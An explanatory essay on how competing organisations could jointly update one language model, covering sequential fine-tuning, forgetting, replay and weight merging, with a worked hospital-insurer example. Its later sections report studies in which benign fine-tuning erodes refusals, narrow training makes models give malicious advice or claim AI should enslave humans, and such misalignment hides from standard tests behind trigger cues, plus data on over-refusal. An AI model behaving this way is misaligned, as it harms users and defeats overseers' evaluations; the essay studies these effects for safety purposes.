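# Aligning one AI model that many competing organisations keep updating

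## What does it mean for several organisations to update one model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Most organisations let the company that built the model set its weights, but several organisations can share one set of weights and each make changes to it. If their goals conflict, a change that helps one may harm another, and somebody has to decide how far to adjust the model towards each organisation's goals.

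A principal is an organisation whose goals the model should serve and which can influence its training. The shared model is the set of weights the principals have in common. An update is any change to those weights made for a principal's benefit. The steward is the party that runs the training and applies the updates. Update rights are the powers to propose, inspect, approve, block and reverse updates, and the steward may hold all or only some of them.

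Suppose a hospital group, an insurer and a patients' association share a medical adviser. A patient asks it about a condition with two reasonable treatments, one costly and one cheaper. The adviser can recommend the costly treatment (T), recommend the cheaper one (C), or set out both and leave the choice to the patient (B). The three organisations disagree about which of these answers the patient should read.

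### How training changes a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, after which it reproduces the patterns in that data. At each step of training, software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the desired output more likely. The same weights take part in many different answers, so an update for one purpose can undo part of what an earlier update achieved, which is called interference.

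Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as Google Cloud explains it, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small layers inserted among them, called an adapter. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for that grid consists of two smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and the model adds their product to the original grid. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

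Desired outputs are easy to specify for some tasks and hard for others. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* recommends labelled examples for well-defined tasks such as classification, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for complex summaries or creative writing. In RLHF, people rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores how well an answer to a given prompt fits the preferences behind the rankings. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

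In the medical example each organisation has its own reward model. For the patient's question they return these (made-up) scores:

| Answer | Hospital group | Insurer | Patients' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: recommend the costly treatment | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C: recommend the cheaper treatment | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: set out both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a principal cares about the average reward over those answers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a principal's valuation of a model as this average, the sum of each answer's reward multiplied by its probability. An adviser that recommended T to half of such patients and C to the other half would be worth 0.5 to the hospital group and 0.45 to each of the others. An adviser that always set out both would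 be worth 0.5 to all three. Although setting out both is no principal's favourite answer, no way of alternating between T and C gives every principal at least as much. Which answer the adviser should give still depends on the rule for combining the scores.

### Three routes into the weights

The simplest way for a principal to change a shared model is to train it after the others have finished. The hospital group fine-tunes the adviser, the insurer trains the resulting model further, and the patients' association then trains the insurer's version. Developers already train their own models in successive rounds, and the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established. Rival organisations therefore have a reason to fight over the order in which they train.

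Merging lets principals update a model without taking turns. Each principal trains its own copy of the same starting model, and the steward combines the copies into one. The steward usually does this with task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. For example, if one weight starts at 0.20, and the hospital group's training moves it to 0.50 while the insurer's moves it to 0, the two task vectors contain +0.30 and −0.20 at that position. Adding their average to the starting weight gives 0.25. If the insurer had instead trained after the hospital group, it would have started from 0.50, and the final value would have depended on how aggressively and how long it trained. A single weight means little by itself, and only testing can show whether a compromise across billions of weights preserves what either principal wanted.

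Federated learning often consists of repeated merging. The steward sends out the current weights, and each party trains them briefly on its own data and returns only the change. The steward then averages the changes and sends out the updated weights for another round. This appeals to organisations that want to keep their data secret. Apheris, a company that runs such training for drug makers, says that each partner's proprietary data stays within its own secure environment.

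A principal can also report a reward model instead of changing the weights. The steward collects a reward model from every principal, combines them into a single objective using an aggregation rule, and trains once for everybody. Sun and colleagues analyse a service of this kind. The provider announces in advance how it will combine the reports and what it will charge. Each group reports its reward model and its number of members, and all of them receive the same fine-tuned model. The main reason to share is that a separate model for every group is often too expensive, though data privacy can also be an obstacle to separate models. The paper's examples of groups are departments within one company and hospitals in one city with different specialisations.

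These routes differ in what the parties must share and what the steward can inspect. A principal that trains the model in turn needs access to the shared weights, or must give its data to a steward who trains on its behalf. A principal that merges hands over altered weights, whose effects the steward can test but cannot easily infer from the weights themselves. Reported rewards are the easiest to inspect, and they make the conflict explicit before training, because the steward has to write down how much each principal's score counts. But a reported reward is only a statement of what the principal wants, and the principal may have reason to distort it.

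### What the principals disagree about

Some updates conflict because principals want the model to do different jobs. The hospital group may want the adviser to draft discharge letters while the insurer wants it to sort claims. Other updates conflict because principals disagree about facts. The hospital group may believe that the costly treatment prevents many relapses, while the insurer believes it prevents hardly any. Principals can also accept the same relapse figures but disagree about values, such as how much money a prevented relapse is worth or whether an adviser should steer patients at all.

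Different jobs stop causing conflict once the model has ample capacity, meaning enough weights to meet every principal's requirements at once. A request for a discharge letter and a request to sort a claim are different prompts, so a good answer to one doesn't rule out a good answer to the other. Sun and colleagues formalise this by assuming that the model can express any function from prompts to answer probabilities, which lets them analyse each prompt on its own. Disagreements over facts and values remain under that assumption because they concern the same prompt. When the patient asks about treatment, the model has one set of probabilities for T, C and B, so it cannot give most of the probability to T and also to C, however many weights it has.

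Labelling each prompt with the principal it comes from partly solves this problem. A large enough model can then answer the hospital group's staff in one way and the insurer's staff in another, which settles any dispute in which each principal cares only about its own conversations. Labels don't settle the dispute over the patient's question, because all three principals care about the same reply.

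The ample-capacity argument describes what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith report that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They suggest, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a developer's working judgement without measurements, but it is a reason to expect that updates for unrelated jobs will sometimes interfere with each other, even in very large models.

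Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values also need different remedies. A good clinical trial could settle how many relapses the costly treatment prevents, and honest principals would then revise their rewards, but it could not settle how much preventing a relapse is worth. A steward who sees only the rewards cannot tell which kind of disagreement is behind them. The insurer's score of 0 for T might reflect a belief that the treatment is useless or a wish not to pay for it. Asking principals to report their factual beliefs separately from their preferences would help, though they could misreport those beliefs too.

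Better engineering does not remove the part of the conflict that is about values. LaCroix (2026) makes this point in general terms in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, using the principal-agent framework, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party acts on another's behalf. LaCroix argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully open to inspection, yet still be misaligned because it pursues one group's goals at the expense of others. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance more than of engineering alone. That seems right for a hospital group and an insurer. The problem is less pressing for the groups Sun and colleagues have in mind, which share core values and differ only in focus.

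### How common the arrangement is in 2026

It is hard to find a leading developer that lets other organisations update the main weights of its model. The developer decides what goes into those weights, and customers adapt the model by giving it instructions or, where the developer allows it, by training an adapter or a separate version.

OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to it, and a broad group from different functions approves the final text. The public can send feedback. Developers who build on the models can use instructions, which don't change the models' weights, to override defaults such as tone and format, but neither they nor their users can override the hard rules.

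OpenAI is also reducing customers' access to fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost self-serve access on 7 May 2026, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

Anthropic offers less fine-tuning. As of October 2026, its programming interface for Claude did not include it, although the company invited interested customers to ask. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reserve the option of offering it. They also let customers opt in to having Anthropic train models on their data, which gives those customers some influence on later models but no say in what Anthropic does with the data. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model that customers could fine-tune,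 Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Askell and Carlsmith call operators and users "principals", meaning people whose instructions Claude should give weight to, but Anthropic does the training.

Google allows more adaptation and keeps it separate from the main model. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads examples and chooses an adapter size, and each job produces the customer's own tuned model. Google Cloud states in an undated privacy document for business customers that the underlying model stays frozen and that anything tuning adds is kept in a layer within the customer's instance. Two rival insurers can therefore tune the same Gemini model without affecting each other, which is the main appeal of adapters as a remedy for conflict.

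With AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, an organisation can start from intermediate versions of Amazon's Nova models, mix its own data with Amazon's at every stage of training, and apply its own reward functions. The result is that organisation's own model. Similarly, anyone can download an open-weight model and change all its weights, but the changes stay in that copy unless somebody merges them back.

The closest commercial example of a model that many customers continually reshape comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current model, distils them into reward signals and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It produces a new version every five hours. Customers' behaviour therefore changes a model they all use, but Cursor decides what counts as a reward and whether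 each new version goes live, so a customer with unusual goals has no way to push the model towards them.

Competing organisations have trained a model together in drug research. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how five pharmaceutical companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, in under ten weeks without sharing their data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also reported on the partnership. The companies compete for the same markets, but they want the same thing from the model, because a predicted structure either matches the real protein or does not. The hospital group and the insurer have no such common standard for what the model should tell the patient.

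## What happens when one organisation trains after another?

Suppose the hospital group trains the shared medical adviser and the insurer then trains it further. The insurer's training doesn't reward the model for keeping what the hospital group added. Some of the earlier behaviour usually survives, but how much depends on how the two sets of examples interact. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

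### How later training weakens earlier training

At each step, training software computes the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. It then moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. While the hospital group trains, every batch comes from the hospital group, and the loss on its examples falls. Once the insurer takes over, the software computes the loss only on the insurer's examples, so the loss on the hospital group's examples can rise without anything correcting it. Hou and colleagues explain forgetting as a disturbance of the internal representations or decision boundaries that earlier tasks depend on.

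The damage from one step depends partly on the angle between the two gradients. Write g₁ for the gradient of the hospital group's loss, g₂ for the gradient of the insurer's loss and η for the size of the step. A step for the insurer changes the hospital group's loss by approximately

−η (g₁ · g₂) + ½ η² (g₂ · K g₂)

where K describes how the hospital group's loss curves around the current weights. If the gradients point in opposing directions, g₁ · g₂ is negative and the hospital group's loss goes up. If they are at right angles, that part is zero, but the part with K remains. Just after the hospital group has trained, the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in its loss, and most steps away from the bottom lead uphill. An update can therefore do harm by drifting sideways, without pushing against the earlier one at all.

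The dispute over the patient's question is a direct conflict. If the hospital group prefers T to C and the insurer prefers C to T, DPO on the hospital group's pair raises the probability of T relative to C, and DPO on the insurer's pair lowers it. The gradients for the two examples point in exactly opposite directions. Most of what two organisations teach a model is less directly opposed, and experiments have mostly studied these less direct conflicts.

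### Two objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference objectives, one after the other. The second stage continued training the LoRA adapter from the first. They repeated this with four public datasets and in both orders.

The main measure is the reward margin. For a pair of answers, it takes the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, subtracts the same gap in the original model, and multiplies the result by a constant. A margin of zero means the preference is the same as in the original model. The second measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the gap widened, for which 50% is neutral. The table gives scores for the first objective before and after training on the second.

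| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | Margin of the first objective | Accuracy on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
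| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, while the reverse order cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%. Neither margin fell back to the original model's level. On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty each gained from later training on the other, because they reward much the same answers. Training on instruction following alone had already given honesty a margin of 7.47. Two organisations whose objectives overlap that much run little risk of undoing each other's training by taking turns.

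The PKU-SafeRLHF rows suggest that signal strength matters as well as compatibility. The harmlessness data in PKU-SafeRLHF produced a margin about fifteen times as large as the HH-RLHF harmlessness data did, and later helpfulness training increased that margin further. If the same holds for rival organisations, a principal with blunt, consistent demands will keep more of its influence than one with nuanced preferences, which would give every principal a reason to write blunter examples.

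A single average can mislead a principal about what it has lost. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by ten points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others. On HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though helpfulness declined overall, and losses were largest on the pairs where the model had been most confident. A hospital group in that position could see the largest losses on its clearest cases.

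On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness and then helpfulness gave better results for both than the reverse order, which doesn't support the idea that whoever trains last wins. The final margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness, compared with 0.609 and 0.228 in the reverse order. The differences are small and come from one random seed, so they may be noise. Still, a steward with the resources should try more than one order, since some orders may waste the principals' contributions.

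### Harm without head-on conflict

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two objectives conflicted directly by measuring the cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Across all eight runs it averaged between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The second stage also moved the adapter almost exactly at right angles to the position it had reached in the first stage. The distance it moved predicted the damage poorly. The UltraFeedback adapters moved furthest, by 16% of their length, and neither objective lost anything, while coherence in HelpSteer2 lost 22% of its margin after a movement of about 5%.

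These results count against direct conflict as the main cause of the losses. Bhandari and colleagues think that drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the earlier examples explains them better, though they call their evidence suggestive. A steward who screened for harmful updates by checking whether they oppose earlier ones would have missed the loss of two-thirds of the helpfulness margin.

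But the cosine figures don't rule out some direct conflict. The adapter contains about 84 million numbers, and in that many dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ran into this problem when they tested whether fine-tuning reverses a model's safety training. When they compared only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most, they found modest directional effects in the model's last layer. So opposition in a few important adapter weights could disappear in an average over all 84 million.

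The difficulty also depends on the data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets in HH-RLHF share fewer than 1% of their prompts and contain no pair with reversed labels. The hospital group and the insurer disagree about the same prompt, so their dispute is harder than any in that dataset.

### Order as a weighting nobody chose

Taking turns gives some principals more influence than others, without the explicit weights that a steward must set when combining reported rewards.

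In HH-RLHF, harmlessness kept 76.4% of its margin after one later update. If four principals trained in turn and every update left 76.4% of each earlier margin, the first principal would end with about 45% of its original margin, the second with 58%, the third with 76% and the fourth with all of it. Treated as voting weights, those are roughly 16%, 21%, 27% and 36%. Helpfulness kept only 31% of its margin, and at that rate the first principal would end with 3%. These projections are extrapolations, since Bhandari and colleagues trained only two stages and provide no evidence that losses compound at a steady rate.

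*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found an even larger difference in losses between early and late tasks in a four-stage customer-support study. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan of Dialpad, which sells business phone and support software, trained Qwen3-8B to classify what customers want, then to answer questions, then to summarise conversations, and finally to respond as a chatbot. They compared the final model on each task with a specialist trained on that task alone. With full fine-tuning, the final model scored 25.9% on intent classification, compared with the specialist's 99.5%. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, it scored 21.0 on question answering, compared with 39.6, and 48.4 on summarisation, compared with 53.0. It lost no performance on the chatbot task, which came last.

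Before this training, the model had classified 89.7% of intents correctly, so an organisation that cared only about that task would have done better to leave the model alone than to train it first and let three others train it afterwards. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the order, intent classification kept 98.9%, and the score on the chatbot task, which now came first, fell from 42.3 to 27.4.

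The decline can be uneven. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, web search, e-commerce and instruction following, in that order, much as developers add abilities to commercial models. Search training reduced the mathematics score only from 25.8 to 23.3. E-commerce training then cut it to 6.0, slightly below the untrained model, and cut the search score from 45.2 to 14.6. Instruction-following training, though unrelated to search, raised the search score back to 33.5. A principal's share therefore depends on which principals train after it, as well as how many. The partial recovery also suggests that e-commerce training had made some of the search ability inaccessible without destroying it. Hou and colleagues describe similar findings, in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable.

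Wang and colleagues had later versions of the model score the same passages of text to see where the changes fell. Later versions almost always agreed with the mathematics-stage model where it had been nearly certain of the next token, and the changes were concentrated where it had been uncertain. If a shared model is also uncertain on contested questions, later training will change its answers to those questions most easily.

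Rotating the turns or batching several updates together would share out the disadvantage of going early more fairly, though the updates could still interfere.

### Safety training always goes first

A developer's safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Every organisation that adapts the finished model trains it after the developer, and this later training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse even when none of the later examples are harmful.

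In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They ran all six possible orders and then sent each model 240 harmful requests. On average, Mistral-7B's compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. No order brought either model back to its starting level.

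The amount of damage depended on the order of training. Llama's final compliance rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and both models did worst when science questions came last. Science training raised Llama's compliance only to 10.4% when it came first, but the runs that ended with it finished at 47.7% on average. An organisation in such a sequence could not work out its share of the blame by testing its update only on the original model.

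### Remedies and their costs

Joint training avoids the problem of order by mixing everybody's examples into one run. In the Dialpad study, jointly trained Qwen3-8B averaged 58.1 across the four public tasks, against 58.6 for four separate specialists. Laskar and colleagues recommend joint training as the practical default when an organisation needs a single model. But in their study, one company held all the training data and wanted all four tasks done well. Rivals would have to hand their examples to the steward, who would have to retrain the model whenever one rival changed its data. The steward would still need a rule for weighing contradictory examples about the same prompt.

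Replay requires less, because the steward only has to keep a small sample of earlier examples and mix it into each later update. For every 5,000 task examples, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. They compared two ways of using the sample. Supervised replay trains the model to give the stored answers, whereas distillation trains it to keep its output scores close to those of the original model on the same text. The figures below are averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model turned down.

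| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful compliance | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

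Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to where they began, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a principal watching only its own task would not have noticed these differences.

Choosing between the two methods for a shared model partly means choosing whose wishes to protect. Distillation tends to preserve whatever the model did before, including behaviour that some principals wanted to change. Supervised replay gives more influence to whoever writes the stored answers, because those answers are used in every later update. The mix of prompts also matters. In two training orders on Mistral, a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 percentage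 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. Storage can also become expensive. Wang and colleagues point out that replay for agents, which act through tools, requires keeping the old training environments and reward systems as well as the old examples.

A steward without access to earlier examples can restrict how the weights change. LoRA does this to some extent, and in the Dialpad sequence it left intent classification at 78.6%, far above the 25.9% under full fine-tuning but still below the untrained model. Bach and colleagues tested stronger restrictions while training models on four harmless tasks in turn. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, cut average harmful compliance from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5-7B but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. With O-LoRA, which gives each task an adapter restricted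 to directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters, the rates were 16.5% and 23.3% respectively. O-LoRA lowered Qwen2.5's task performance by about three points but slightly improved Llama's. A penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs barely reduced harmful compliance in either model.

Bach and colleagues got the lowest rates, 10.2% and 18.3%, by choosing training examples instead of restricting weights. They computed the size of each example's gradient and trained only on the 20% of examples closest to the median size. Average task scores held up, but the method took 51% more computation. It suits a steward who wants to protect earlier principals, but it could be unfair to a new one. An example has a large gradient when the model's current answer is far from the desired answer. In their data, many such examples were questions that called for very short answers, so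 leaving them out did little harm. But if an insurer wants to change what the adviser recommends, the examples with large gradients could be the ones that matter most.

The type of training may also affect how much a model forgets. Hou and colleagues report that methods such as RLHF, which train a model on its own answers, cause less forgetting than methods that train it on answers collected beforehand, because they change its existing behaviour less. Some developers now use this property to combine abilities. According to Wang and colleagues, the makers of DeepSeek-V4 let the model write its own answers while several specialised versions of it act as teachers and correct each token. But Wang and colleagues found that recovering one ability in a single shared model can degrade another. Their e-commerce stage did great damage even though it ended with reinforcement learning, but it had begun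 with fine-tuning on collected transcripts.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to leading models, because Laskar, Bhandari, Ruellan, Bach and their co-authors all ran their sequential experiments on models with four to nine billion weights. Larger models have more room to keep several behaviours apart, but Hou and colleagues cite one study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one to seven billion weights.

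### When narrow training spreads

Besides weakening what an earlier principal wanted, an update can add behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning about them. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave malicious advice, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

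Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, at rates of up to 40%. If the insurer trained the shared adviser to leave out expensive treatments without telling patients why, its examples might resemble subtly bad medical advice, and the hospital group's staff could see the effects in conversations unrelated to insurance. This is conjecture, but the control experiments make it reasonable. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and in the original tests, training on the same insecure code did not produce it when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. An insurer that stated its cost rule openly in its training prompts might therefore do less damage.

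Susceptibility varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions from the same field as the training data. Their score is the increase in a behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. It averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen may have seemed immune simply because its unusual architecture left the adapter with less of the model to change.

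Domingues and colleagues also found that the eight questions used in the original work can fail to detect changes in a model. On average, their models scored zero on those questions after training on insecure code, but the measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. A steward who relied on a single misalignment rate would have approved that update.

Several organisations updating a model may do more harm together than one would alone. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increases broad misalignment. The paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Removing those directions from the activations during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight gradients left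 it at 26.6%. This is another reason to doubt that comparing weight updates will reveal which ones conflict.

Some of the spillover may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. A steward could use such predictions to decide which topics to test most thoroughly.

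Training on a later organisation's well-behaved data may hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Mixing the two kinds of data in one run had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts but to 22.3% of prompts with the coding cue. Even the teaching examples that had looked safe in the original tests produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled the training data.

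If the patients' association trained the adviser last, using only careful and honest conversations, the adviser might do well on every ordinary test but still misbehave on prompts resembling the insurer's data. To find the fault, the steward would need test prompts modelled on the insurer's training examples, and the insurer may not want to disclose those examples.

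## What happens when separately trained updates are merged?

When updates are merged, the order in which the principals train does not matter, because each trains a separate copy of the model. Any interference arises when the steward combines their task vectors (the trained weights minus the starting weights).

### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

Suppose the adviser had only three weights. The hospital group's task vector is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and the insurer's is (−0.2, −0.3, 0). The two updates move the first weight in opposite directions and the second by the same amount, and only the hospital group's update changes the third.

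Plain averaging adds the mean of the task vectors to the starting weights. Here the mean is (0.1, −0.3, 0.05). The two changes to the first weight mostly cancel out, and the third weight moves half as far as the hospital group wanted.

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a coefficient that the steward chooses. The sum here is (0.2, −0.6, 0.1), and a coefficient of 0.5 gives the plain average. A coefficient of 1 restores the hospital group's full change to the third weight, but it moves the second weight twice as far as either principal moved it. The steward can also give each principal its own coefficient, which makes their relative influence explicit.

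The rule in *TIES-Merging* (2023) aims to stop opposing changes from cancelling out. It has three steps, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out formally:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. (With only three entries, assume that all of them survive.)
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries. For the first weight the total is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the elected sign is positive.
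3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign. For the first weight that leaves 0.4.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's task vector | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Insurer's task vector | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| TIES | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The TIES result is identical to the hospital group's task vector. The insurer's update lowered the first weight, but TIES discarded that change because it was smaller than the hospital group's. If the insurer had changed the weight by −0.5, the elected sign would have been negative and TIES would have discarded the hospital group's change instead. Under plain averaging, a principal's influence grows steadily with the size of its update, whereas under TIES a slightly larger change can determine the merged weight by itself. Both rules give larger updates more influence,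 so a principal might enlarge its own on purpose.

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much a principal cares about it, since size also depends on the number of examples, the learning rate and the length of training. Scaling all task vectors to the same length before averaging, as Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) do in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, partly corrects for this. In the example, scaling shrinks the hospital group's vector to about (0.28, −0.21, 0.07), but TIES still chooses the hospital group's sign for the first weight.

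### When a merge matches joint training

It is surprising that averaging weights works at all. Two networks trained from different random starting points may store the same feature in different places, so their average mixes unrelated features. Copies of one pretrained model mostly keep their features in the same places. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) give a bound on the remaining damage. The loss of the averaged model exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most

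(L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Copies that stay close together therefore merge safely, in a limited sense. Applied to the hospital group's loss, the bound promises a result not much worse than halfway between the hospital group's own model and the insurer's, and the hospital group may find halfway unacceptable.

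Merging models to reconcile conflicting preferences goes back to *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). They trained copies of a Llama model with seven billion weights by RLHF, each on a different reward model, and then interpolated between the trained weights. Two training runs gave a range of compromises, whereas joint training needs a new run for every weighting of the rewards. They scored each method by how far its compromises fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, where one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy, interpolation scored 0.367 and joint training 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, interpolation scored 1.176 and joint training 1.186.

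Averaging the weights of separately trained models can give a similar result to training one model jointly. If RLHF reaches its optimum, an answer's log-probability equals its log-probability in the starting model plus its reward divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting, up to a constant. Averaging these log-probabilities for two principals therefore gives exactly the model that joint training on their average reward would produce. Rame and colleagues argue that averaging weights approximates averaging outputs as long as the weights stay close.

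This example uses the hospital group's and insurer's scores for T, C and B, a starting model that gives each answer equally often, and a penalty strength of 0.25. Training for the hospital group alone gives T a probability of 87% and B 12%. Training for the insurer alone gives C 81% and B 16%. Averaging the two copies' log-probabilities gives T and B 35.5% each and C 29%. So a merge can in principle promote a compromise, here B, that neither principal trained its copy to prefer. But if the hospital group had trained with half the penalty, its rewards would have counted twice as much in the merge, even though the steward weighted the two copies equally.

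The approximation depends on the weights staying close, and sharing a starting point does not guarantee that. In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), two control policies for a simulated running robot started with the same weights and trained on 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures of the same two objectives. Although their goals were similar, interpolating between their weights produced no adequate compromise.

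Even a successful merge may produce little gain for the organisations to share. In one of Rame and colleagues' experiments, training a model to locate small objects in images made it worse at locating large ones. An equal average of models specialised in small, medium and large objects performed about as well as the starting model, and joint training did no better. Organisations with strongly opposed goals could therefore each pay for training and end up with a model about as good as the one they started with.

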